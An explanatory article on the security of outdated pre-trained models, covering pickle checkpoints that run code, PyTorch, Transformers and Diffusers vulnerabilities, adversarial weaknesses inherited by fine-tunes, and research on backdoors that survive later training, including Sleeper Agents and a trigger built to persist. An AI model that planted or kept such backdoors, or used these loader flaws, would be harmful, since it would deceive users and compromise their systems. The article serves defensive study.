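# Outdated and unmaintained pre-trained models: how security flaws persist and how to trace a model's origin

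## What a pre-trained model consists of and what it means to stop maintaining one

A pre-trained model is a machine-learning model that one group has trained and that others download and run without training it themselves. Publishers share most open models through a model hub, a site for publishing and downloading them. The largest is Hugging Face. Publishers eventually move on to newer work, but the old files, along with any security flaws in them, stay on the hub and on the machines of everyone who downloaded them.

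The small text classifier distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english, which dates from around the start of 2020, labels English text as positive or negative. Its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, reports 91.3% accuracy on a standard set of test sentences, compared with 92.7% for a larger model, BERT. Suppose a company downloaded the classifier in 2021 to sort customer messages and has run it ever since. Possibly nobody there chose it. Hugging Face's course chapter *Transformers, what can they do?* shows that a programmer can ask for a sentiment classifier without naming one, and the software then picks and downloads a default. The teaching notes *Hello world Transformers 🤗* reproduce program output in which this classifier is the default. The output includes a warning not to rely on defaults in production. The model is still popular. An undated listing,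 Hugging Face's *DistilBERT release*, shows a last update on 19 December 2023 and 3.38 million downloads, though the period they cover is unclear.

### The parts of a model repository

The company downloaded the model from a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change to them. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, call the repository the common unit of reuse on Hugging Face. Nearly all of the company's download consists of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. The model has 67 million weights, which fill 268 megabytes at four bytes each. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in time. Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* repository lists several copies of the weights, in different serialization formats (ways of writing them to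 a file) for different software. The oldest copies include a PyTorch file in Python's pickle format, which can carry executable code.

The other files are much smaller. The configuration file is 629 bytes and describes the architecture, including the number and size of the layers. The tokenizer files hold a vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into numbered pieces, since the network computes only with numbers. A loader, the software library that reads model files and builds the running model, needs all these files to match. With another model's vocabulary, the same weights would produce nonsense.

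Many newer models have two parts that the classifier lacks. Models for conversation come with a chat template, which arranges the turns into a single text in the format of the training data. FriendliAI (2025), a company that sells model hosting, warns that chat may break without the template file. Some repositories also include their own Python code, usually because the loader does not support their architecture. Running this code requires trusting whoever wrote it, and loaders tend to have a switch for it, usually named trust_remote_code, as in Snowflake's documentation.

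The last part is the model card, a README file with machine-readable metadata at the top. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers to use the card to describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation results, but many leave most of this out.

### Names, commits and revisions

A program requests a model by name. By default, the download function fetches the latest version of the repository's main branch and keeps a copy in a local cache, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. The latest version can change from one day to the next. Each saved change is a commit, identified by a hash, which is a long string of letters and digits. By late 2024, the classifier's repository had 26 commits, and the newest had the shortened hash 714eb0f.

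Strictly, a revision is one exact state of a repository, identified by its commit hash, but the revision parameter in Hugging Face's software also accepts a branch or tag name. A forum thread, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, distinguishes the revision the caller requests, such as "main", from the fixed commit the loader resolves it to. Pinning means requesting the fixed commit from the outset. It requires the full hash, since the download function does not accept the seven-character form. Without a pin, two servers that the company set up a year apart could be running different files under the same name.

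### Models made from other models

Few models on a hub are trained from scratch. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and traced them to 299 base models. The classifier's makers also started from an existing model. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a general language model, by training it further on labelled sentences from film reviews. DistilBERT in turn comes from BERT by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The page for shahd882's *my-sentiment-model* lists that model as one of 141 declared fine-tunes of the classifier.

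Hugging Face's metadata can record three relations between a model and its parent besides fine-tuning. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the loader applies on top of an unchanged base model. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, commonly as 8-bit integers, which would shrink the classifier to about a quarter of its size. Publishers declare the parent themselves in a field called base_model, but the file format doesn't require them to.

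### Unmaintained, deprecated, superseded, withdrawn, deleted

People use these words interchangeably, though they call for different responses.

| Term | Meaning | What a user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unmaintained | The publisher no longer examines or fixes reported flaws, whether or not it announced this | Often nothing |
| Deprecated | The publisher has announced that nobody should use the model any longer | A notice, usually on the model card |
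| Superseded | The publisher offers a newer version | A link on the model page, if the publisher filled in the new_version field |
| Withdrawn | The publisher or the hub no longer offers the files for download | A notice or an error |
| Deleted | The repository no longer exists, and its card and history went with it | A "not found" error |

A deprecated model may have no security problem. Sentence Transformers asks people not to use its *bert-base-nli-cls-token* model because the model's sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of sentences) are of low quality. This notice appears on the model's card, above the usual instructions for loading it.

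Deleting a model from a hub does not remove the copies people have already made. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, disappeared from Hugging Face after researchers objected that its training data may have included real images of child sexual abuse; they reported the removal in IEEE Spectrum. Dhruv Nair, a developer of the Diffusers library, then told users that the model should still load if the repository was in their local cache, and that others would have to name an alternative repository. Copies also remain on Hugging Face. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of the "now deprecated" original, although the original had been removed. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an owner has deleted a repository or made it private, because both return the same error.

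Hosted models, which run on the provider's machines and which customers reach over a network, retire differently. The provider announces a shutdown date, and on that date every request fails. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes in which developers moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Even with a deadline, Kim estimates that 82% of these moves came after the shutdown, though coders classed only 40% of the late ones as production repairs. A downloaded model has no shutdown date. The company's classifier will go on labelling messages for as long as the server runs, and no failed request will prompt anyone to look at it.

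A model's age is a poor guide to whether anyone maintains it. A commit list that Palo Alto Networks holds for an established sentence-embedding model includes a change dated 28 January 2026 that keeps the tokenizer compatible with version 5 of the Transformers library, so somebody still maintains that model. A fine-tune uploaded last week may already have no maintainer. The card of *my-sentiment-model* is empty, so a reader cannot learn from it whether anyone would answer a report. The classifier's repository has shown no activity since December 2023, which could mean either that it needed no changes or that nobody was checking.

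### Why the lack of maintenance matters

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers the subject in one sentence: "Using outdated or deprecated models that are no longer maintained leads to security issues." The entry recommends a patching policy and a maintained version of the underlying model, but it does not explain how the harm arises. A stored file does not decay, so the weights that the company downloaded in 2021 still compute exactly what they computed then.

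Other people learn more about them after release, as users and researchers find flaws. The classifier's own history has a mild example. In 2022 a contributor added a mention of bias to the model card, but the PyTorch weights stayed as they had been since around the start of 2020. The company's copy is older than the note, so unless someone went back to the model page, the company has neither a fix nor the warning.

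Reissuing is rare partly because of cost. Jiang and colleagues interviewed an engineer who described a large language model with known problems from its pre-training that nobody had retrained "because it is too large". *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of 1.72 million hours of GPU time for training Llama 2 70B, a large open language model from Meta. But cost doesn't fully explain why reissuing is rare, since a classifier with 67 million weights is cheap to retrain. Probably nobody has the job of doing it. Even if the publisher issued corrected weights, the 141 fine-tunes would still contain whatever they took from the old ones until each owner repeated the fine-tuning.

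Attackers have the same file as the company. They can test inputs against it on their own machines for as long as they like, using methods developed after its release. An input that causes an error in one copy will cause the same error in every identical copy.

Ordinary software has the same problem, but developers have decades of practice in dealing with it. A package's maintainer edits a few lines of source code and publishes a new version number, and the user's tools report that an update is available. Each of these steps is harder with models. A model usually has no source code to edit, and OWASP describes models as "binary black boxes" in which static inspection can offer little assurance. The nearest equivalent to source code is the training data and scripts, but Ajibode and colleagues found that only 15.6% of releases included information about the training dataset in their repositories.

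Version numbers are little help in working out how a model has changed. Hugging Face has no official versioning scheme for models, and the same researchers counted 148 naming practices there. Where names distinguished major from minor versions, the major ones involved more types of change (31 on average, against 10), but the categories of change did not differ significantly, so users cannot tell from the number what kind of change to expect. Neither the name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of changes to weight files. Microsoft's model catalogue lists the classifier both as Microsoft's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, at version 14, and as Hugging Face's *distilbert-distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, at version 5. Neither number corresponds to anything in the original repository's name.

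A new version of a model commonly gets a new repository with a new name, so a program that requests the old name keeps receiving the old model. The new_version field only puts a link on the old model's page for people to read. If the publisher instead replaces the files under the existing name, a program that isn't pinned to a specific version may pick up the change without notice.

Some of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed thought maintenance mattered little for models because the engineers fine-tune whatever they download. That is reasonable if the concern is accuracy on a new task, but fine-tuning often fails to remove the parent model's security flaws.

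### Loader, file and weights

A flaw in an old model can be in the loader, the file or the weights, and the remedy depends on which.

If the loader mishandles what it reads, the company needs a newer loader but can keep the model. However, old models do not always work with new loaders, which is why some need edits like the one for Transformers version 5. If nobody adapts a model, its users have a reason to stay on an outdated library.

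If the problem is that the file's format can carry code as well as numbers, the company can keep the same weights in a safer format. This is easy for the classifier. Hugging Face's scan marks its pickle file as safe, and in 2022 a contributor added a copy in safetensors, which holds the numbers and a description of them but no code. A company that downloaded the model in 2021 and has not updated its copy since is still loading the pickle file.

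A new loader or a new format doesn't remove a flaw in the weights, because both are meant to reproduce the weights exactly. The flaw may be a bias, a weakness to manipulated input, or a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone has to retrain the model, or the company has to replace it or put checks around it. Retraining or replacing the model will also change some of the labels on ordinary messages, so the company has to test the whole application again.

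## Flaws in model files and in the software that loads them

Loading a pickle file is closer to running a program than to reading a table of numbers. Whether it is safe to load depends on who wrote the file and which version of the software reads it. The company with the 2021 copy of the sentiment classifier still loads a pickle file.

### How a pickle file can run code

Python's pickle module can save almost any Python object and rebuild it later. A typical PyTorch checkpoint is a dictionary that pairs the name of each group of weights with an array of numbers. Pickle saves this dictionary as a sequence of instructions. When someone loads the file, a component called the unpickler carries out the instructions in order.

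Most pickle instructions only create a number or a piece of text, or put an item into a dictionary. For more complicated objects, the file can include instructions to import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. Ordinary checkpoints rely on this, because PyTorch rebuilds each array by calling one of its own functions. But pickle does not limit which functions a file may name. An attacker can name one that runs a system command, and the unpickler will call it with the permissions of whoever started the program.

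All of this happens while the file loads, before the model receives any input. The file can still supply a complete set of weights, so a user who then tests the model's accuracy will see nothing wrong.

PyTorch's weights_only setting for torch.load, the function that reads checkpoints, keeps the format but restricts the unpickler. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, the setting is meant to limit a file to simple types such as dictionaries, lists and tensors (PyTorch's name for arrays of numbers). If a file references a function outside a short approved list, loading stops with an error.

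PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which restricts what a pickle file can do when it is loaded, did not exist in 2021 and became the default only in version 2.6.0. A server that still runs its 2021 software will therefore run any code contained in a pickle file it loads. Some old checkpoints fail to load with the setting on because their publishers saved the whole model object instead of just the weights, and the quickest way to get these models running is to turn the setting off.

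### Two failures of weights_only

Even with the weights_only setting on, a malicious file could run code. Ji'an Zhou found the first way to do this, CVE-2025-32434 (CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public numbering system for security flaws). The project's advisory gives the affected versions and the remedy (GitHub Advisory Database, *PyTorch*, 2025). PyTorch's security page had described loading with weights_only as safe, so even a careful user who followed the documentation was exposed just by loading a malicious file.

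The flaw affected every version up to 2.5.1. PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0, which came out in late January 2025, about eleven weeks before the advisory of 18 April. The list of affected versions goes back to 1.0.0, so it includes some that are too old to have the setting. On those versions an attacker doesn't need the flaw, because an ordinary malicious pickle is enough.

Upgrading to 2.6.0 was enough for about a year. In January 2026 a second advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), described another flaw that Zhou had found in the same restricted unpickler. The unpickler did not properly check some instructions, or whether an array's declared size matched the data in the file. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code that way. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

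That second entry names the affected package as pytorch and lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2, but people install PyTorch from Python's package index under the name torch. A tool that compares installed packages with this entry alone would probably miss a vulnerable copy.

Some reports of unsafe loading never lead to a fix. In November 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, told Hugging Face that a malicious checkpoint could run code through its Diffusers library. Three days later Hugging Face closed the report as "informative" and confirmed that it would make no changes. Since no fix is planned, users of the library have to avoid checkpoints from people they don't trust.

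### What safetensors does and does not protect

The safetensors format, unlike pickle, has no feature for running code. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header, which is plain text in JSON, a common data format. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader reads the header, checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. It doesn't import or call anything that the file names. The code that reads the header could still have an ordinary bug.

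This protection covers the weights file and nothing else in the repository:

- The configuration is a separate file, and in 2026 researchers showed that one field in it could make a loader download and run code.
- Chat templates are small programs in a language called Jinja, which the loader runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Hugging Face was still strengthening that sandbox in Transformers 5.22.2, which Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) dates to 6 November 2026.
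- Python code bundled with the model is executable whatever format the weights are in.
- The weights, and any backdoor in them, are the same in either format.

The old pickle file often stays in the repository alongside the safetensors copy, as it does in the classifier's. Recent versions of Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading language models, load the safetensors copy when there is one. A 2021 version predates safetensors, so it can load only the pickle file.

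### How common pickle still is

*PickleBall* (August 2025) has the most recent figures. It tracked the formats of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 21% of the models were available only as pickle. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. The classifier isn't part of the 21%, because it has a safetensors copy. The figure also excludes the very large number of models with few downloads, where the share could be quite different.

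*PickleBall* also reports that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising. This is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, so someone who fetches only the safetensors file from a repository with both formats may still add to the pickle total.

Hugging Face has tried to speed up the switch to safetensors with a tool that converts a model's weights and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), owners had not accepted 83.5% of these proposals. Some owners may have had reasons to decline, but an unmaintained repository has nobody to accept a proposal, so its main branch will probably stay unchanged.

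### A configuration file that ran code

Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers, regardless of the weights format because the attack was in the configuration file. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, a report by Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traces it to several design decisions that did little harm separately.

When Transformers loaded a model, it copied every field in the configuration file into an object in memory, including fields that only the library was supposed to set. One of these, _attn_implementation_internal, selects the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. From version 4.50.0, the library could also fetch alternative attention code, called a kernel, from the hub. If the internal field contained a repository name, Transformers downloaded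 the Python package there and imported it, which ran the package's code.

Through this route, a configuration file could cause a stranger's code to run regardless of the trust_remote_code setting. Users had assumed that the file was only data and that leaving the setting off prevented such code from running. A victim only had to load the model in the normal way on a machine with the optional kernels package installed.

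Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0, from 29 August 2025, through 5.2.x as affected. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, ten days after the report. The new version ignores the dangerous internal fields and requires trust_remote_code for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, arguing that a list of forbidden fields protects only against those developers have thought of.

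News of the flaw reached users much more slowly than the fix did. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in one bullet among other kernel repairs, without a severity or CVE number. The CVE record came out on 24 May, 81 days after the release. At about that time, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

Those downloads overstate how many machines were at risk. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix, but only 1.7 million of the kernels package, which the attack requires. Most installations of the vulnerable versions therefore probably lacked the package. Pluto Security argues that this concentrates the risk, since servers that have the package tend to have graphics processors, cloud credentials and valuable data.

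### A check in the wrong place

Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which loads models that generate images, video and audio, also has a trust_remote_code setting. Several ways to bypass it came to light in 2026. According to *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), they were possible because Diffusers checked for custom code only as part of downloading a repository. It then read the configuration again from the local copy and imported any custom code it found there, so code that the check missed, or that never went through the download function, could run without the user's consent.

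Three CVE numbers cover the flaws:

| Flaw | How code avoided the check | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44513 | The check looked at the wrong repository's files, or did not run because the model was already on disk | Request custom pipeline code from a second repository, or load a local copy containing custom component code |
| CVE-2026-44827 | When the user requested no custom code, the loader still looked for a file named None.py, which the check ignored | Load the model with default settings |
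| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration and the remaining files came in separate requests, and the repository could change in between | Download an unpinned model while the attacker was changing it |

The project's advisory for the first flaw is GitHub Advisory Database's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026). The GitHub Advisory Database has a separate entry with the same title for CVE-2026-44827, and PyPA Advisory Database's *Diffusers* (2026) covers CVE-2026-45804. According to these advisories, the flaws affect all versions before 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani date that release to 30 April 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. The new version checks for consent when the library loads a custom module, wherever the module came from.

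CVE-2026-44827 required only an ordinary request for a model, so even users who had never heard of custom pipelines were exposed. The first advisory's description of those affected as anyone who loads a model "with custom pipelines" is therefore too narrow, and The Hacker News repeats it in its account of all three flaws.

CVE-2026-45804 was the hardest to exploit because the attacker had to change the repository between two requests. The gap was roughly half a second according to the advisory, and about 0.3 seconds when Zaban and Shani measured it. An attacker couldn't reliably target a particular user, but could repeatedly change a popular repository and attack some of the people downloading it. Pinning the model to a commit hash removed the risk, because both requests then returned the same revision.

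Loading from a local folder also prevented this attack, but it allowed one form of CVE-2026-44513 because Diffusers did not run the check on local copies. People who keep old image generators often have only a local copy, particularly if the original repository is gone. The maintainers advise users who cannot yet upgrade to look for unexpected Python files in the main folder and the component folders. A file called None.py would be an obvious warning sign.

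After version 0.38.0, Hugging Face fixed another bypass of trust_remote_code in Diffusers 0.42.1, released on 27 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The GitLab Advisory Database describes a further flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-5241, that ran a repository's code even when the user had explicitly forbidden it. Leaving trust_remote_code off is still worthwhile because it blocks such code in the ordinary case, but after this many failures it makes sense to treat unfamiliar models like unfamiliar programs. Pluto Security recommends loading them in an isolated container with no credentials and no outgoing network connection.

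### When an old model holds back the library

Upgrading the library fixes all of these Diffusers and Transformers flaws except the checkpoint problem that Hugging Face declined to change. But an old model can make the upgrade impossible. Suppose the company also runs a second model, which came with its own Python code because Transformers did not support its architecture. The publisher wrote that code for version 4 of Transformers and has since stopped maintaining it.

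Then Transformers 5.0.0 comes out, the first major release in five years according to NewReleases' *Transformers v5 release notes*. It removes many functions that Hugging Face had long marked as deprecated, and it changes how the library loads weights and splits text into tokens. If the model's code calls a removed function, the model stops with an error. The fix may take only a few lines, but the publisher isn't there to make it. The company goes back to version 4.57.6, and the model works again.

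CVE-2026-4372 affects that version, and the fix that Pluto Security names is in 5.3.0, which also includes the change that broke the model. So the company can't apply the fix without first dealing with the model. Any other model that runs in the same installation is equally exposed, even if it would work with version 5. If the old Transformers release needs an old version of PyTorch, the company may be unable to update PyTorch either.

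The trust_remote_code setting doesn't protect the company from the second model, because the model won't run unless the company turns the setting on. Turning it on also exposes the company to another flaw that Zaban and Shani found. In some cases Transformers fetched a newer version of the code than the one it had originally resolved, so a publisher could replace harmless code after the user had agreed to run it. The library printed a warning with advice to pin a revision, but still ran the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

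A model tied to an old library needs two repairs, where an ordinary loader or file flaw needs one:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the loader | CVE-2026-4372 | Upgrade the library |
| Flaw in the file | Weights in pickle format | Replace the file with a safetensors copy |
| Model tied to an old library | Bundled code that runs only on Transformers 4 | Replace the model or update its code, then upgrade the library |

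The classifier needs only the first two remedies, because it has no bundled code and Transformers supports its architecture directly. The second model needs more work, but in the meantime the company can reduce the risk by giving it its own container, so that everything else can move to version 5. If the model doesn't need the kernels package, the company can also uninstall it, because CVE-2026-4372 can't be exploited without it.

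Operating-system distributors often apply a security fix to the older version they already supply, which spares users the incompatible changes in a new one. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a PyTorch update from Debian, a Linux distribution, among the advisories for that flaw, and Red Hat issued several updates for CVE-2026-5241. These fixes help only people who get the library from the distributor. They also make version numbers less reliable, since a repaired copy may have the same main version number as a vulnerable one.

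### When older software is less exposed

A newer installation can have a serious flaw that an older one lacks. The code that made the CVE-2026-4372 attack possible arrived in Transformers 4.56.0, so a server with a 2021 version never had it. If the company had upgraded to 4.57 in late 2025 and installed the kernels package, it would have introduced the flaw.

The official record, the CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), instead lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because Pluto identifies the code change that made the attack possible. But a scanner that follows the official record will still report the 2021 installation as vulnerable. Scanners may also wrongly flag some very old Diffusers releases, because the advisory for CVE-2026-44513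 gives the version that introduced the flaw as unknown and therefore lists every version back to 0.0.1.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, described a more recent Transformers flaw in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (1 September 2026). In versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, one function saves a repository's Python file to the local cache before asking the user for permission. The code doesn't run at that point, but it stays on the disk even if the user refuses, and a later load of a trusted model could pick it up. CERT/CC knew of no fix at the time and advised users to inspect or clear the cache periodically.

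The 2021 server is still unsafe because it does not restrict pickle. Checking each flaw against the installed version and optional packages is more reliable than judging by the software's age.

The company's risk also depends on what the server loads, because all of these attacks need a file or repository that the attacker controls. If the server loads only the harmless copy of the classifier that it has had since 2021, and nobody else can change that copy, an attacker cannot use them. The attacks become possible if someone tries out a new model in the same installation, or if the server fetches the classifier again by name without a pinned revision.

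## Flaws in the weights and how derived models inherit them

Upgrading the libraries and switching to the safetensors copy would not change the classifier's 2021 weights or remove any flaw in them. Models fine-tuned from the classifier started with the same weights, so they may also have the flaw, even if their model cards never mention it.

### Flaws that no upgrade removes

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In text, a misspelling or synonym that a reader would hardly notice can be enough. A sentiment classifier might then label an angry complaint as positive, sending it to the wrong queue.

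An attacker has to plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data or the weights before other people download the model. Accuracy tests on ordinary messages don't reveal the backdoor, because those messages don't contain the trigger.

Models can also memorise private data. Large language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and outsiders can sometimes use a technique called membership inference to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Deleting the record from the dataset does not change weights that people have already downloaded. A tampered parent model can also expose the data used to fine-tune it. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on backdoors in pre-trained language models, cites work on "privacy backdoors", which an attacker plants in a pre-trained model to make membership inference more effective. If a company fine-tuned such a model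 on customer messages, its customers' records would be at risk.

Weak resistance to misuse mainly concerns models that answer requests. Publishers train these models to refuse harmful requests, so the refusals depend on the weights. People keep finding ways around refusals after a model's release, and an unmaintained model gets no further training to counter them.

### Why fine-tuning often leaves a flaw in place

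Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the model's errors on the new examples. If the company fine-tunes a backdoored model on its own messages and none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor never causes an error. Training therefore does not directly correct the backdoor, although changes that reduce other errors may happen to disturb it.

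For one small step of training on clean data, the effect on the backdoor is roughly:

change in backdoor error ≈ −(step size) × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

The backdoor error is low when the trigger works reliably. A gradient is a list of how quickly an error would grow if each weight increased. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training gradually weakens it, and if they are largely unrelated, the backdoor stays roughly as it was.

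A child model probably inherits its parent's weakness to adversarial inputs because it reuses the parent's internal features. These are intermediate values, representing things like word meaning and tone, that the network computes from the text and then turns into a label. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier findings that these values remain very similar to the parent's after fine-tuning. If a certain synonym distorts one of them in the parent, it is likely to distort it in the child too.

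Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, looked for components that two language models both use to judge whether scripts in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, are malicious. The models, each with eight billion weights, were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a relative with extra training in cybersecurity. Fetterman matched 293 pairs of malicious and harmless scripts that contained the same suspicious commands, then copied internal values from one script's run into the other's to see which components affected the verdict.

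In Foundation-Sec, interfering with four components in a single layer removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious" and reversed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relied on the same layer and the same component near the input, but weighted the individual components in that layer differently. The security training apparently adjusted an existing mechanism rather than building a new one. Fetterman calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base model, but both models derive from the plain Llama 3.1 8B, which is presumably where the shared mechanism comes from.

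### Measuring what a child inherits

The transfer rate is the share of inputs defeating the parent model that also defeat the child. In an invented example, a tester has 400 altered messages that the company's classifier gets wrong. If 232 of them also defeat a fine-tune of the classifier, the transfer rate is 58%.

The 58% success rate alone is weak evidence of inheritance, because some altered messages would fool almost any model. The tester tries the same 400 messages on an unrelated model that does the same job, and 80 of them (20%) succeed. Only the gap of 38 percentage points, or 152 messages, suggests that the child inherited something. The comparison is fair only if the two models are about equally easy to fool in general. The tester should also leave out messages that a model got wrong before anyone altered them.

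The main study of this question on Hugging Face, *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), collected 45,688 text classifiers and found a declared or described parent for 64.66% of them. The company's classifier was the most popular parent, with 137 children. Of the family lines, 96.48% consisted of one parent and one child.

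The researchers then attacked 20 models, including the company's classifier. They also compared parent with child in ten pairs, but the classifier was not in any of them. They took 100 samples from each of four collections of English film and product reviews and applied six attack methods, which altered characters, words or whole sentences. On average, 52.70% of the attacks succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 78%. Replacing words with synonyms was the most effective method.

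In the eight pairs built on BERT-type models, the attack success rate was on average 16.84 percentage points higher for the child than for the parent. In the two pairs built on Electra, another type of language model, it was lower for the child. The paper also gives an average increase of 12.60%, which would fit an average over all ten pairs, although the introduction attributes it to the BERT models alone.

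Qin and colleagues report a transfer rate of 78.57% in their results and 71.3% in their introduction, and do not explain the difference. They compare the higher figure with a success rate of 58.24% for attacks that start from ordinary samples. The gap of about 20 points is some evidence of inheritance, but the study had no unrelated model for comparison. Some reviews may be easy to attack in any model, which would raise the transfer rate even without inheritance.

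The choice of models adds to the doubt. The study tested all of them on English reviews, although one detects suicidal posts and another judges the sentiment of Japanese text. It is unclear what counts as a wrong answer when a suicide-risk model classifies a film review. The study is decent evidence that popular classifiers are easy to fool, but weaker evidence that models derived from them inherit specific weaknesses.

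*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) provides stronger evidence from image models that other people had fine-tuned from public pre-trained networks, known as backbones. In more than 20,000 comparisons, the researchers varied how much the attacker knew about the target's training. An attacker with only the backbone's weights did significantly better than one who had to probe the target with queries, and nearly as well as one with full access to the target. Having those weights was also as useful as knowing everything about how the target had been trained. Keeping a fine-tuned model private therefore offers limited protection if its backbone is public and the attacker knows which one it is.

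For language models, Tan and colleagues found that weaknesses in a public base model's safeguards carry over to its fine-tuned versions.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Research on backdoors as a supply-chain problem goes back to the 2017 paper *BadNets*, whose method adds a fixed trigger to some of the training examples. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig described weight poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor by altering a pre-trained language model's weights. Developers usually train a downloaded model further, so researchers began to ask whether the backdoor would still work afterwards.

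Safety training did not remove the backdoors studied in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to the summary in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), these backdoors involved code vulnerabilities and stayed active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of backdoor through two rounds of ordinary training. The researchers planted each one in small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trigger made the model refuse to label sentences from SST-2, the collection of film-review sentences that the company's classifier also learned from. The researchers then acted as a user who did not know about the backdoor. They fine-tuned the model first on clean SST-2 sentences,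 which a user might also do to clean up a suspect model, and then on mathematics and programming tasks mixed with some SST-2 sentences.

The results for LLaMA3.2-1B, one of the models, depend heavily on the type of backdoor. The percentages show how often inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's response.

| Type of backdoor | At release | After clean SST-2 training | After maths and programming |
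|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: fixed trigger in the training data | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| BadNet-CE: trigger chosen to work well at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit: direct edit to the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan: trigger chosen to survive training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean training almost eliminated the simplest backdoor. The direct edit initially worked only about half the time, but further training hardly affected it. P-Trojan, the researchers' own method, kept working 99% or 100% of the time in all three models. It uses a trigger whose gradient is similar in direction to the legitimate task's, so training on that task also maintains the backdoor.

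The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the smallest model, BadNet scored 0.20 and fell from 100% to 70% after clean training, while P-Trojan scored 0.60 and stayed at 100%. Since 0.20 is positive, the one-step formula predicts that clean training would strengthen BadNet's backdoor. But the formula holds only for very small steps, and the researchers measured similarity only at the model's last layer, so the formula is a rough guide to a full training run.

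Later training weakened P-Trojan in one setting. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics and programming without any SST-2 sentences, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. The model's accuracy on SST-2, its intended task, also fell, to 81%. Mixing SST-2 sentences back into the training data raised accuracy to 88% and the backdoor's success rate to 100%. A user who tries to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore also preserve a backdoor tied to them.

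Another option is to check inputs while the model is running. A detector that examines the model's internal activity caught 99% of the inputs with P-Trojan's trigger but also flagged 10% of ordinary ones. If the company receives 10,000 messages a day, it would get about 1,000 false alarms.

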